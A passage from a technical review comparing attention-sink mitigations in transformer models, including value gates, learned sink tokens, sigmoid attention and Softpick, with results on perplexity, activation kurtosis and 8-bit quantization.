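The value gate lowered perplexity by 3%, whereas the learned sink hardly changed it. Both made 8-bit storage workable. The learned sink had the lowest kurtosis before conversion, so a failure to remove outliers doesn't explain its weaker result. In BERT, all the methods had nearly the same perplexity, and the value gate led only slightly after conversion, at 4.64 against 4.79.

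Bu and colleagues explain the advantage with a feedback loop. A sink's value vector receives a large gradient because the sink gets so much attention. Training then shrinks the vector, so attending to the sink adds even less to the head's output. A closed gate cuts off this gradient. But according to their formulas, a gate computed from the residual stream cuts it off too, so the argument doesn't explain why value vectors are a better input.

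The paper also describes its gate in two inconsistent ways. The main text applies each gate to the value vector a head reads, as Wang does. The appendix multiplies the head's output by a gate computed from the current token's own value vectors, which would make it an output gate like that of Qiu and colleagues. On a small artificial task, the gate prevented a sink from forming on the first token. The experiments by Wang and by Qiu and colleagues suggest that only an output gate does this, so the appendix may describe the version that Bu and colleagues ran.

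The "learned sink" is also unclear. The paper describes it as a token with a fixed learned embedding but cites gpt-oss, which has no such token. Gates therefore beat some kind of learned sink at 125 million parameters, but the result may not apply to sink logits. Wang's value gate also beat the sink logit at 124 million parameters, but by a much smaller margin.

### Attention without a sum of one

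Sigmoid attention and Softpick remove the sum-to-one constraint by replacing the softmax. Sigmoid attention gives each token the weight $\sigma(s_{ij})$, whatever the other logits are, so a head can output almost nothing by keeping all its logits low. But a strong match no longer reduces the weight on poor ones, and the total weight grows with the length of the text. A thousand tokens with logits of 0 have a total weight of 500, and their logits would have to be about −6.9 for the total to be 1. Dividing by the text's length keeps the total small, but it probably caused the poor task scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

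Softpick works much like clipped softmax. In the 340-million-parameter models that Su and colleagues describe, it lowered kurtosis from 33,510 to 340. In the form they give, it is as hard to combine with fast attention software as clipping is. They also warn that softmax replacements can flatten attention too much for tasks where a head must concentrate on a few tokens.
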